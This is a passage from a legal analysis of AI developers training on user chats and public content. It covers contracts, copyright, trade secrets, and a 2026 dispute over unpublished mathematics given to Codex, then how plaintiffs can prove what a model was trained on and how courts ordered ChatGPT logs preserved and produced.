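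No court has decided who is right. In May 2026, Judge Charles Breyer sent Khan's claims to arbitration because Khan had accepted Figma's terms. Those terms also left it to the arbitrator to decide whether the dispute belonged in arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Startup Founder Must Arbitrate AI Training Claims Against Figma* (2026).

ConductAtlas' *Figma Terms of Service* quotes an older version of the terms that lets either side ask a court for an injunction against misuse of intellectual property. In *Photobucket*, such an exception kept one of Niki Hughes's claims out of arbitration because the claim concerned intellectual property. It arose under a federal ban on removing copyright information, such as an author's name. But Brimmer paused that claim, along with the other plaintiffs' cases, until her arbitration ends.

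Unlike the chatbot user, the blogger has no promise to enforce, but she also has no contract with the developer that could keep her out of court. Arbitration may suit a customer with a large individual loss, but $20 claims are rarely practical unless thousands of people can bring them jointly, and many arbitration clauses forbid that.

### Business contracts that bar training

Companies often buy AI services under contracts that forbid training on their data, or allow it only if they opt in. The first three steps are then fairly easy, because the promise is in a signed agreement and lawyers for both sides may have negotiated what "training" includes. A careful customer makes sure the definition covers evaluating models, generating synthetic data and training on de-identified text.

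Breach is still hard to prove from the outside. It helps if the contract lets the customer audit the developer's records, or requires the developer to keep logs showing where each customer's data went. Without such terms, a business may know little more than a consumer does, and it could have to sue to find out how its data was used.

Suppose a law firm pays $30 a month for each of 200 accounts under a contract that bars training, while a similar consumer plan that allows training costs $20. If the developer trains on the firm's documents for a year, the price difference is $24,000. That is roughly the value of what the firm paid for and did not get, though it may be too high because business plans usually include other features. The firm might also recover the cost of investigating the breach and notifying its clients.

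Larger losses are harder to recover. If a competitor extracted a confidential strategy from the model, the firm's client could lose far more than $24,000. But software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap damages at about a year's fees. Like Mr. Hughes in the Photobucket case, the client also may be unable to enforce a contract it did not sign.

A customer can try to avoid these limits by bringing other claims. A ban on training helps the customer show that it took reasonable steps to keep its information secret, which trade secret law requires. Khan's suit against Figma included a trade secret claim. A software company that registers its code promptly could seek statutory damages for copyright infringement if the ban limits the license.

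An injunction may be worth more than damages. Courts usually refuse to order a company to perform a contract if money would be an adequate remedy, but the harm from training is hard to measure in money, as it was for the missing notices in *Jacobsen*. A judge could order the developer to stop using the documents and delete its stored copies without requiring it to destroy the model. A customer with enough bargaining power can also negotiate a contract term that sets a fixed payment for each breach. Courts generally enforce such terms if the amount is a reasonable estimate of the harm.

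## Hard cases between public content and private conversation

The woman wrote both her public blog post and her private chat, but a lot of text is harder to classify. Users paste in novels they did not write, and some make a private chat public by sharing a link. Social media users post publicly, but under a contract with the platform. In 2026, two groups of mathematicians asked whether OpenAI had trained on unpublished ideas they had typed into its products.

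| Case | Main areas of law | Who could sue | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novel pasted into a chat | Copyright | The novelist or her publisher | Whether fair use covers training on it |
| A shared chat that search engines index | Consumer protection, privacy, copyright | The user and people she mentions | Whether a no-training promise covers the public copy |
| Posts that a platform trains on or sells | Contract, consumer protection, data protection | Users and regulators | Whether new terms reach old posts |
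| Unpublished mathematics | Trade secrets, contract | The mathematicians | Whether an idea stays secret if the developer may train on it |

### A novel pasted into a chat

Suppose a student pastes a recent novel into a chatbot and asks for a summary of each chapter. She can license her own questions to the developer but not the novel, because she doesn't own its copyright. If the developer trains on the whole chat, it copies the novel without permission and must rely on fair use.

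Developers, including OpenAI in its consumer terms, try to protect themselves by making users promise that they have the rights to whatever they submit. The promise might give OpenAI a claim against the student, but the novelist never agreed to it, so she can still sue OpenAI. Not knowing that the text was someone else's is no defense to infringement in the US, although it can sometimes reduce the damages.

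The student's copying may well be fair use, since she wanted help with a book she was reading. That would not settle whether the developer's training is also fair use. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court judged the specific use the plaintiff challenged, and training a commercial model is a different use from summarizing a book for one reader.

The 2025 rulings on books do not quite fit these facts. Anthropic had either bought or pirated its books, but this developer did neither. The developer would argue that a customer gave it the file, and the novelist would answer that the developer still got a free copy of a book that was on sale. If the student had downloaded the novel from a shadow library, the US Copyright Office's approach would count that source against the developer only if the developer knew about it.

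The developer might also cite the DMCA's safe harbor, which protects online services from damages for storing material that users upload, if they meet conditions such as removing it on request. The safe harbor could cover the saved chat, but it is hard to apply to training, which the developer does for its own purposes rather than to show the student her file.

When a subscriber pastes a newspaper article into a chat, the developer gets the text without its crawler visiting the publisher's site, so the publisher cannot accuse it of ignoring robots.txt or getting around a paywall. In Europe, the publisher may have used robots.txt to opt out of the text and data mining exception, but that file covers only its own site. The publisher would have to argue that the opt-out still applies to the article once it is pasted into the chat, and that the developer lacked lawful access because only the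 subscriber had paid. Both arguments are reasonable, but the EU's highest court has not ruled on either.

In practice, the student's settings protect the novelist more than any of these rules do. The novel normally stays out of the training set if the student has switched off training. Otherwise, the novelist will probably never find out if it was used.

### A shared chat that search engines index

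ChatGPT users can create a web link to a conversation, and anyone with the link can open it. In 2025, the sharing screen had a checkbox that made the chat "discoverable" by search engines. That July, *Fast Company* found nearly 4,500 shared chats through Google, some of them about users' mental health and relationships. OpenAI removed the checkbox within about a day and asked search engines to drop the pages, but a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 of them. Weeks later, *Forbes* found that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok, whose share button didn't warn users that their chats could appear in search results.

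A user whose chat appeared in search results could sue the developer under state consumer law if the sharing screen misled her. OpenAI has the better defense because its users had to tick a box. But its head of security conceded that the feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident, and a plaintiff would surely quote him. She may also find it easier to prove a loss than someone who complains only about training. If her employer reads about her addiction, for example, she can show who read the chat and what happened as a result.

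Sharing also affects her rights against other AI developers, whose crawlers can now copy the page. These developers have no license from her and would have to rely on fair use, as they do for a blog post. Under California's privacy act, they could argue that she made the information available to the general public. That is a good argument if she ticked the box, but a poor one if she only sent the link to her mother, because she then restricted the chat to a specific audience.

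A user's intent matters more under European law. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that a person "manifestly" makes sensitive data public through a website's settings only if she chose, with full knowledge of the facts, to show it to an unlimited number of people. Someone who misunderstood a checkbox when sharing a chat did not make that choice, and neither did her brother if the chat is about his stroke.

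The hardest question, which no court has decided, is whether a no-training promise still applies to a chat that the user has made public. Suppose the woman switches off training, shares her chat, and OpenAI's crawler or Common Crawl then copies the public page. OpenAI could say that the promise covers chats stored in her account and not web pages. She could reply that the page is the same conversation on the company's own website. Her reply seems stronger, especially if OpenAI's own crawler made the copy, because the FTC has warned companies against breaking such promises through workarounds. OpenAI could also easily filter these pages from any dataset, since it knows the address of its own sharing pages.

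### A platform that trains on its users' posts

A social media post may be as public as a blog, but the platform, unlike an outside scraper, has a license from the person who wrote it. X's terms, for instance, have expressly allowed it to train AI models on posts since November 2024. A platform with terms like these doesn't need to rely on fair use to train on its users' own words, though it still does for song lyrics and press photos that users post without permission.

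Platforms can also sell access to what their users post. Reddit told investors in early 2024 that it had signed data licensing deals worth a total of $203 million. *Timeline of OpenAI* lists Reddit among the company's content partners that year, along with publishers such as News Corp and Condé Nast. Publishers generally own their articles or have paid for them, whereas Reddit's posts belong to its users. The users get no share of the money, but they have little ground to sue because they gave Reddit a license that it can pass on.

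Users have a better case when a platform goes beyond its license. In 2024, 404 Media reported from internal documents that Tumblr's staff had compiled users' data for a deal with OpenAI and the image generator Midjourney. Staff reportedly included private posts and posts from deleted blogs by mistake. It is unclear whether Tumblr handed these posts over. If it did, users could have sued for breach of contract, since a license to distribute public posts would not obviously cover either kind.

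Old posts are the main unsettled issue. Someone who posted in 2012 may have agreed that the site could use her words to "provide and improve" its services, years before anyone trained a chatbot. A platform can argue that training a model improves its services. The FTC's reasoning in *Gateway* suggests that if the old terms did not cover training, a platform cannot simply apply a new policy to old posts. But many old licenses were so broad that the platform may not need a new policy. European regulators can act without waiting for a contract dispute. After Ireland's data protection authority took X to court in August 2024, the company agreed to stop training Grok on posts collected from EU users between May and August. The Cologne court was more lenient when it considered Meta's plan the following year.

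Contributors to a public site may keep little control over what they post. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, they publish answers under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse the text with credit. When the site announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some contributors deleted or defaced their answers in protest. Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. The license did not let contributors withdraw what they had published, though they might still argue that using their answers in a model without credit violates the license.

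A platform's promise not to train AI on its users' posts is also limited, because it does not bind third parties. Bluesky, a social network, has said that it does not train generative AI on its users' posts. In November 2024, an employee of the AI company Hugging Face published a dataset of one million Bluesky posts, which he removed after complaints.

### Unpublished mathematics in Codex

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked together privately for almost a year on the equations of fluid flow. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex.

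The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up," meaning its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. The Euler equations are a simpler version that leaves out viscosity, the fluid's internal friction. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had published a strategy for producing blowups by pushing the fluid with an outside force. Their force was rough, and Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to make it smooth.

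The timeline below combines Buckmaster's account with OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge find a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears rumors that two Millennium Prize Problems have been solved and sets AI agents to work on all the open ones |
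| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumors |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents find a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force |
| September 6 | Buckmaster asks OpenAI whether the model trained on the Codex sessions |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes its proof and says it cannot rule out an indirect benefit from the pair's data |
| September 9 | OpenAI says that Buckmaster's recent prompts could not have influenced the system |

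In a public statement, Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI told him the model "did not look up user data." When he asked again about training, he says, he "did not get an answer." Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as adding, "I do not know whether our data was used." Neither side has published evidence that the data was used.

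The two sides also disagree about credit, though this has little bearing on where the proof came from. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical research, wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck says he objected only to an Anthropic employee writing up OpenAI's proof, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

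### Access, rumor and training

The pair's work could have helped OpenAI in three quite different ways, and the law would treat each one differently.

The most serious possibility would be direct access, in which an employee or an AI agent opened the sessions and read the drafts. OpenAI denies this, stating in its post that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before the pair released it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown added that nobody had looked at the prompts and that the model ran without live web access. The agents did have a stored copy of the internet, but the drafts were not public.

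OpenAI admits that a rumor prompted the project. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem and was "curious if ours could do it too," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The rumor was wrong, because the pair had solved a version of the Euler problem, which carries no prize. It was still useful to OpenAI because it suggested that AI could now solve such problems and that spending millions of dollars on an attempt might be worthwhile. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Willison (2026) compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has an undisclosed flaw can be reason enough to send AI agents to look for it.

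Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI learned something about the method as well. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that he wrote that the word "forced" was "a bright red flag," because almost nobody else he knew of was taking that approach. His suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the official problem itself allows a smooth outside force in a blowup. OpenAI says it assigned separate groups of agents to look for a blowup and to prove that none exists. For the Euler equations, its agents found a blowup with no outside force, a different result from the pair's.

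Published research could also explain the resemblance. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the work of the two Madrid mathematicians. If two teams start from the same papers, similar proofs are weak evidence that one saw the other's drafts.

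The remaining possibility is training, which would not have required anyone at OpenAI to read the sessions or know about them. If Buckmaster's account allowed training, software could have removed identifying details from his prompts and added the prompts to a training set with those of millions of other users.

On September 8, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. But the next evening, it told *The New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months "to have influenced the system in any way, including training."

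The later statement is much stronger but narrower. It covers Buckmaster's prompts since about July 9, whereas the earlier one covered everything both men had done with OpenAI's products. Those two months include the August 15 breakthrough, so if OpenAI is right, the most valuable sessions played no part. The statement does not cover the earlier months, when Buckmaster says progress was slow, or any sessions Alpöge may have run from his own account. OpenAI did not explain in that sentence how it knew. One ordinary explanation is that it had stopped adding user data to the training set before July.

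Live Science could not establish whether Buckmaster used Codex as an individual or under a business agreement, which would normally have kept his prompts out of training. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, suggests in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians demand documentation of the agents, prompts and training data behind the proof. This would help determine priority, though outsiders would find the documentation of the training data hard to check.

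### Andreas Thom's question

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden in Germany, had asked OpenAI about his own chats a few weeks earlier. On August 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had settled ten open problems, one of them by constructing the first non-sofic group. In algebra, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes.

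Astra's proof built on a method that Thom had developed with Gábor Kun. Thom and a colleague in Dresden had been discussing extensions of that method with ChatGPT for months. He emailed Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke, to ask whether those chats were "part of the training data or accessible to the reasoning process." Sellke replied, "that did not happen," according to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*

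When OpenAI published its caveat about Buckmaster and Alpöge in September, Thom concluded that Sellke had answered only the question about access. He called the reply "plainly dishonest." Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom did not claim to have proof that OpenAI had used his chats, but asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

Thom's evidence is not enough to support his charge of dishonesty. Read literally, Sellke's answer denied both possibilities, and OpenAI's later caveat was about other people's data. But Thom is right that the answer needed more support. He had left training switched on until June 29, so his earlier chats may have been eligible, and according to OpenAI's disclosure under the EU's AI Act, GPT-6 Astra was trained on data from ChatGPT. Ruling out training on his chats would have required tracing what happened to them, and Sellke did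 not say that anyone had done so.

Thom was also surprised that Astra used his approach, because most specialists thought methods from quantum games were more promising. As with Navier–Stokes, however, a model could have learned the method from published work, in this case papers by Thom and Kun. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its result relied heavily on their earlier work. Only the use of an unpublished extension would suggest that the model learned from the chats, and Thom has not identified one in the proof.

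### Limits of de-identification

Suppose a prompt reads, "Anna, choose the force so that each swirl strengthens a smaller one." De-identification removes "Anna" but keeps the suggestion, and deleting that too would leave nothing worth training on.

Thom made this point about his own field, writing that de-identification may take away a name but "does not remove the intellectual content of a mathematical idea." Removing the name gives a patient most of the protection she wants, but a mathematician wants her name to stay attached to her idea. If a model learned her method without her name, nobody could credit her for it.

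The process may not even hide who she is. Under California's privacy act, data counts as de-identified only if a company cannot reasonably link it to a particular person. If only a handful of people work on a technique, another expert could probably guess who wrote the prompt.

An idea can also pass into a model without any of its original wording. Willison complains that AI companies do not explain what they mean when they say that data is "used to improve model performance." The phrase could cover several processes:

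- The developer trains the model to predict the text of the chat, as it would with a web page.
- It keeps the user's prompts, has a stronger model answer them, and trains another model on the new answers.
- It turns a chat into a practice problem, such as proving a particular lemma, and rewards the model for solving it.

Training a model to predict the chat itself carries the greatest risk that the model will later repeat the user's sentences. Verbatim repetition is less likely with the other two, but the developer still learns which questions an expert thought worth asking. A mathematician who has spent months finding the right lemma to prove might consider the choice of question the most valuable part of the chat.

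European law gives users somewhat more protection when a company shares de-identified data. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an EU agency had passed coded comments from bank shareholders and creditors to the consulting firm Deloitte. It held that the agency had to tell people who would receive their data, even if Deloitte could not identify them. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) applies the ruling to OpenAI's human reviewers. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not avoid the duty just because its contractors never see usernames. But this is a duty to inform people about the use of their personal data, and it does not give a mathematician ownership of a method.

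### What the law offers for an idea

Copyright would help Buckmaster and Alpöge very little, because it does not protect ideas or methods. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court held that the copyright in a book on bookkeeping could not stop others from using the system it described. Likewise, anyone may use a method for producing a blowup, published or not, if she writes her own proof. Patents don't cover abstract mathematics either.

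If OpenAI had trained on the drafts, it would have copied the words too, which copyright does cover. Even that claim would be weak, because language models wrote much of the pair's text and US copyright protects only what humans write. If the two men were joint authors, either could give OpenAI a non-exclusive license without asking the other, so one man's acceptance of the terms might be enough for both. And a court could order OpenAI to pay for copying the drafts but still give the pair no rights in the theorem.

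Trade secret law is a better fit because it protects information itself, including scientific methods. Under the federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the information must have economic value because other people don't know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The defendant must also have acquired, disclosed or used it wrongfully, so discovering the same thing independently is lawful.

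The $1 million prize and the sum OpenAI was willing to spend might make economic value easier to show than one would expect for pure mathematics. The published strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could not be a trade secret, but the pair's unpublished improvements could have been one until they released them.

Secrecy is the harder requirement to meet. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said that someone who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses her right in it. A developer whose terms allow training would argue that typing an idea into its product is such a disclosure. Judge Rakoff reasoned similarly when he held that Bradley Heppner's chats with Claude were not confidential. The mathematicians could answer that companies routinely store secrets with cloud providers without losing trade secret protection. That comparison works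 well for a business account or an account with training switched off, but less well where the user has let the provider train on her files.

Even a plaintiff with a valid secret must generally show that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that it was using information wrongfully. If an employee had read the drafts and passed the method to the agents, the plaintiff could easily show this. If an automated process had mixed the drafts into a training set, perhaps nobody at OpenAI would have known they contained a secret. Courts have not decided how the knowledge requirement applies when a model learns a secret this way.

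A rumor raises still fewer legal difficulties for OpenAI. News that somebody has solved a problem doesn't reveal the method, and competitors are free to act on it. Someone who leaked the method in breach of a confidence could be liable, as could a company that used it knowing about the breach, but Buckmaster has not identified such a leak. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, worries that mathematicians now have reason to stop sharing "any promising research directions," as Live Science quotes him.

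Buckmaster's contract claim would depend on his account. If he had switched off training or had a business agreement, OpenAI's promise not to train on his prompts would cover everything he typed, including ideas that copyright does not protect. He would still have to prove that the company trained on them. If training was switched on, the terms gave OpenAI permission to do what he fears it did. He could argue that permission to improve a product does not extend to competing with a customer for a discovery, but OpenAI's terms do not obviously contain that limit, and courts are reluctant to add one to an express permission.

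Compensation would be difficult to obtain even after a clear breach. When someone else beats a mathematician to a result, the main loss is credit, which a court cannot easily value in money. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 also limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months.

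## Proving what a model was trained on, and chat logs as evidence

Buckmaster and Thom could not show whether OpenAI had trained on their chats, and most authors and users would have the same trouble. Nobody can read a list of sources from a model's weights. An outsider needs the developer's records, a search of its stored datasets, memorized text that the model reproduces, or a statistical test of the model.

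### The developer's own records

Download logs, dataset lists, internal messages and sworn answers are usually the best evidence of what a model was trained on. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) notes that Judge Alsup relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions in his ruling on Anthropic's training, with no technical analysis of the model's behavior.

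A developer's records can also show where a file came from and what the developer knew about it, which no test of a model can show. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pretrial disputes in the New York litigation against OpenAI, ordered the company to release internal messages about its deletion of pirated books. OpenAI had claimed attorney-client privilege. According to *OpenAI Ordered to Share Documents in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025), Wang reasoned that OpenAI had put its "state of mind at issue" by denying willful infringement, so it could not use the privilege selectively to block evidence about its good faith. Damages could be higher if the messages show that any infringement was willful.

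An author usually sees records of what a model was trained on only by suing and getting past a motion to dismiss, and by then some may be gone. A chatbot user would also want a record linking her account to a training set, but de-identification removes that link to protect her privacy. This makes it harder to prove that the company broke a promise not to train on her chats.

### Searching the datasets

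If the developer still has the training data, the other side's experts can search it for the text. They often look for matching n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). A match of several dozen words of unusual prose leaves little doubt that the developer copied the text into its dataset. The match doesn't prove that a particular model trained on that copy, because developers filter and sample their data before training. An exact search can also miss a text that software has paraphrased.

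The New York litigation shows how much work it can take to prove what a model was trained on. *The New York Times* and other publishers suing OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026) first asked for evidence about the training data in February 2024. At a hearing that September, OpenAI said it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently. It offered a "sandbox," a tightly controlled setup with laptops in one room in San Francisco.

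The publishers' lawyers and experts repeatedly traveled across the country to use it. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. In November, they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. They spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run.

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had been able to search the data all along. They cite April testimony from Vincent Monaco, OpenAI's designated witness, about an internal effort called Project Giraffe. They say the project included tools for finding their articles in the training data. OpenAI disputes the accusation.

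This method suits plaintiffs with a lot at stake. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Someone whose claim rests on a single chat could hardly pay experts to inspect trillions of tokens. Her best hope would be to ask the court to order the developer to run one narrow search for her words.

### Text that the model reproduces

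If a chatbot repeats a long, distinctive passage without looking it up, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. GEMA used ChatGPT's reproduction of song lyrics as evidence of this kind in Munich. The evidence is weaker if the chatbot could have fetched the page from the web, or if the tester supplied much of the passage in the prompt. These doubts help explain why OpenAI asked in March 2026 for the prompts behind an exhibit of copied articles in the *Times* complaint. It also wanted to question the consultant who worked on the exhibit, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports.

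A model's failure to reproduce a text proves very little about whether it was trained on that text. In *Kadrey*, Llama could not reproduce long passages from the plaintiffs' books, although Meta had trained it on them. A developer can also add a filter that stops memorized text from reaching users, even though the text remains in the model's weights.

Memorization varies widely from book to book. In 2025, a team led by the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper estimated that Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's models, had memorized about 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. The estimate for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, was around 0.1%.

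### Statistical membership tests

A membership test tries to infer whether a document was in a model's training data from how probable the model finds the document's words, since training raises those probabilities. But a model also gives high probabilities to predictable writing that wasn't in its training data. Many earlier evaluations of these tests compared older documents with ones published after the training data ended, so a test could appear to work just by detecting differences in topic or style.

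Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem with a controlled experiment. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had published its data and training recipe. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, and swapped one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, into the training data. They compared the resulting model with the institute's original, which had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the substitutions.

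When a document new to the model was inserted once into the training data, training made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average. The effect was real, since the inserted document gained more than its unused partner in 85% of pairs, but it varied too much between documents to identify many of them. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, the test identified only 3.8% of those used in training.

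If an auditor ran the test on 100,000 documents, and the developer had trained on 200 of them, the test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 1,000. A judge who knew only that the test had flagged a document should still conclude that the developer probably did not train on it.

Repetition makes a document considerably easier to detect. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though these figures come from only about 100 pairs at each level. Collections are also much easier to identify than single documents. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had trained on the set. To use this method, an author would need 13 of her articles, similar articles that the developer had definitely not used, and a closely matched comparison model.

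Few outsiders could meet those conditions for a leading chatbot. They would need the model's probability for each token, which developers often withhold, and nobody outside OpenAI could train a near-copy of GPT-6 that leaves out the contested data. Without a comparison model, the test barely beat guessing. But larger models generally memorize more, so one exposure might leave a clearer trace in them than it did in the small model tested. Some short texts were also easier to detect. With a comparison model and a threshold set for that type of text, the test caught 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

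Even a correct positive result may not show which copy the developer used. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that a positive score cannot prove an individual copyright or licensing claim, because it may reflect training on a near-identical text. Suppose the woman from the earlier examples posted her paragraph about her brother's stroke on her blog and also typed it into a chatbot that promised not to train on chats. If the model later repeats the paragraph, she has shown that the developer probably trained on it. But if the developer took the paragraph from her blog, it kept its promise and can argue fair use. Only the developer's records or datasets could show which copy it used.

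### A famous book and a single chat

The evidence available for a bestselling novel is very different from the evidence for a private chat that the model saw once.

| Evidence | Famous novel | Private chat seen once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's records | A download log or dataset list may name the title | The chat is one of millions, probably without its author's name |
| Dataset search | Any distinctive sentence may find several copies | Works only if the developer kept the original wording |
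| Reproduction | Possible, especially for widely quoted passages | Very unlikely |
| Membership test | Often positive, though quotations and reviews may explain part of the score | Usually inconclusive |

When a novel has been widely copied, it is easier to show that a model has learned it but harder to show where the developer got it. That gap is serious under Alsup's approach, which treats a pirated file differently from a scanned paperback. By contrast, if a chatbot repeated unusual details from an unpublished chat to a stranger, the source would be fairly clear, but the chat's author will almost never obtain such an output.

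### What developers must disclose

Disclosure laws could reduce this work for outsiders. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system available to Californians. The summary includes the data's sources, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026). The EU's template calls for more detail about how the developer obtained the data.

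| | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The developer's own | Fixed form |
| Scraped pages | No separate category; the developer describes its sources or their owners | A separate section for crawlers, collection dates and the most heavily scraped domains |
| User conversations | No separate category | A separate section for chats with the model and data from the developer's other products |
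| Amount of data | Number of data points, in general ranges | Broad size bands for text, images and other types |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | A separate section, including which models generated it |

Neither law requires a list of individual works or users, so an author who reads "publicly available web data" in a California summary learns almost nothing about whether her book was used. AB 2013 also requires developers to say whether their data includes personal information, but it takes its definition from the state's privacy act, which excludes much publicly available information. A developer could therefore arguably answer "no" even if its scraped pages contain many names.

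The EU template's list of domains could be more useful. Large developers are supposed to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content scraped, so a newspaper might learn that a developer had copied its site. The list would help an individual blogger less, since a small site may fall outside the 10%, and a blog on a shared platform may appear only under the platform's name. But none of the developers in the AI Accountability Lab's review had named the specific sites it crawled. For chatbot users, the template provides only a general answer about whether the developer trained on conversations.

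Europeans can also use the GDPR to ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. This may produce their stored chats, but it is less likely to produce de-identified copies in a training set, because the company can decline if it shows that it cannot tell whose they are.

Grok's developer, xAI, sued in late 2025 to block AB 2013 under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on March 5, 2026. He criticized the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he did not hold that the law was constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses.

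In its appeal to the Ninth Circuit, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, filed a brief in July arguing that the public needs more transparency about AI systems (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). The dispute concerns only high-level summaries, and a law that required developers to identify every work would presumably face stronger trade secret objections.

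### The order to keep every chat

Chat logs can also be evidence of what a chatbot wrote. The New York plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT copied their work in its replies as well as in training, and its conversation logs are the most direct record of those replies. If the logs show ChatGPT reproducing an article for an ordinary user, OpenAI cannot say that a plaintiff's consultant engineered the result.

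In January 2025, *The Times* asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025). On May 13, Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted and those in the "Temporary Chat" mode, which OpenAI normally erases after about 30 days. That autumn, after about five months, the court ended the general duty to save new chats. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* presents the episode as an example of tension between data privacy and the transparency of AI systems.

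### The demand for 20 million chats

The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The sample came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. It left out business, education and API customers, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports.

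The two sides then disputed what OpenAI had agreed to hand over. OpenAI said it had offered to search the sample and produce the relevant chats, while the publishers said it had promised the whole sample and broken that promise. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats in de-identified form, and on December 3 refused to reconsider.

OpenAI (2025) objected, telling Judge Stein, who oversees the case, that handing over the chats would be one of the largest transfers of private information a federal trial court had ever ordered. It pointed out that even after de-identification, the chats would contain what people had written about their finances or immigration status. The users were not part of the case and had no chance to object.

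OpenAI proposed searching the sample for the plaintiffs' work and using automated labels to describe everything else. The publishers had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were directly related to their content, or 200 to 1,200 chats in a sample of 20 million.

### Why the privacy objection failed

In US discovery, evidence generally has to be relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. Wang found the chats relevant because those that reproduced the publishers' articles could support the infringement claims, and the rest could bear on OpenAI's fair use defense by showing what else people do with ChatGPT. On this view, even a request for a soup recipe is relevant, because it shows a use unrelated to reading the news.

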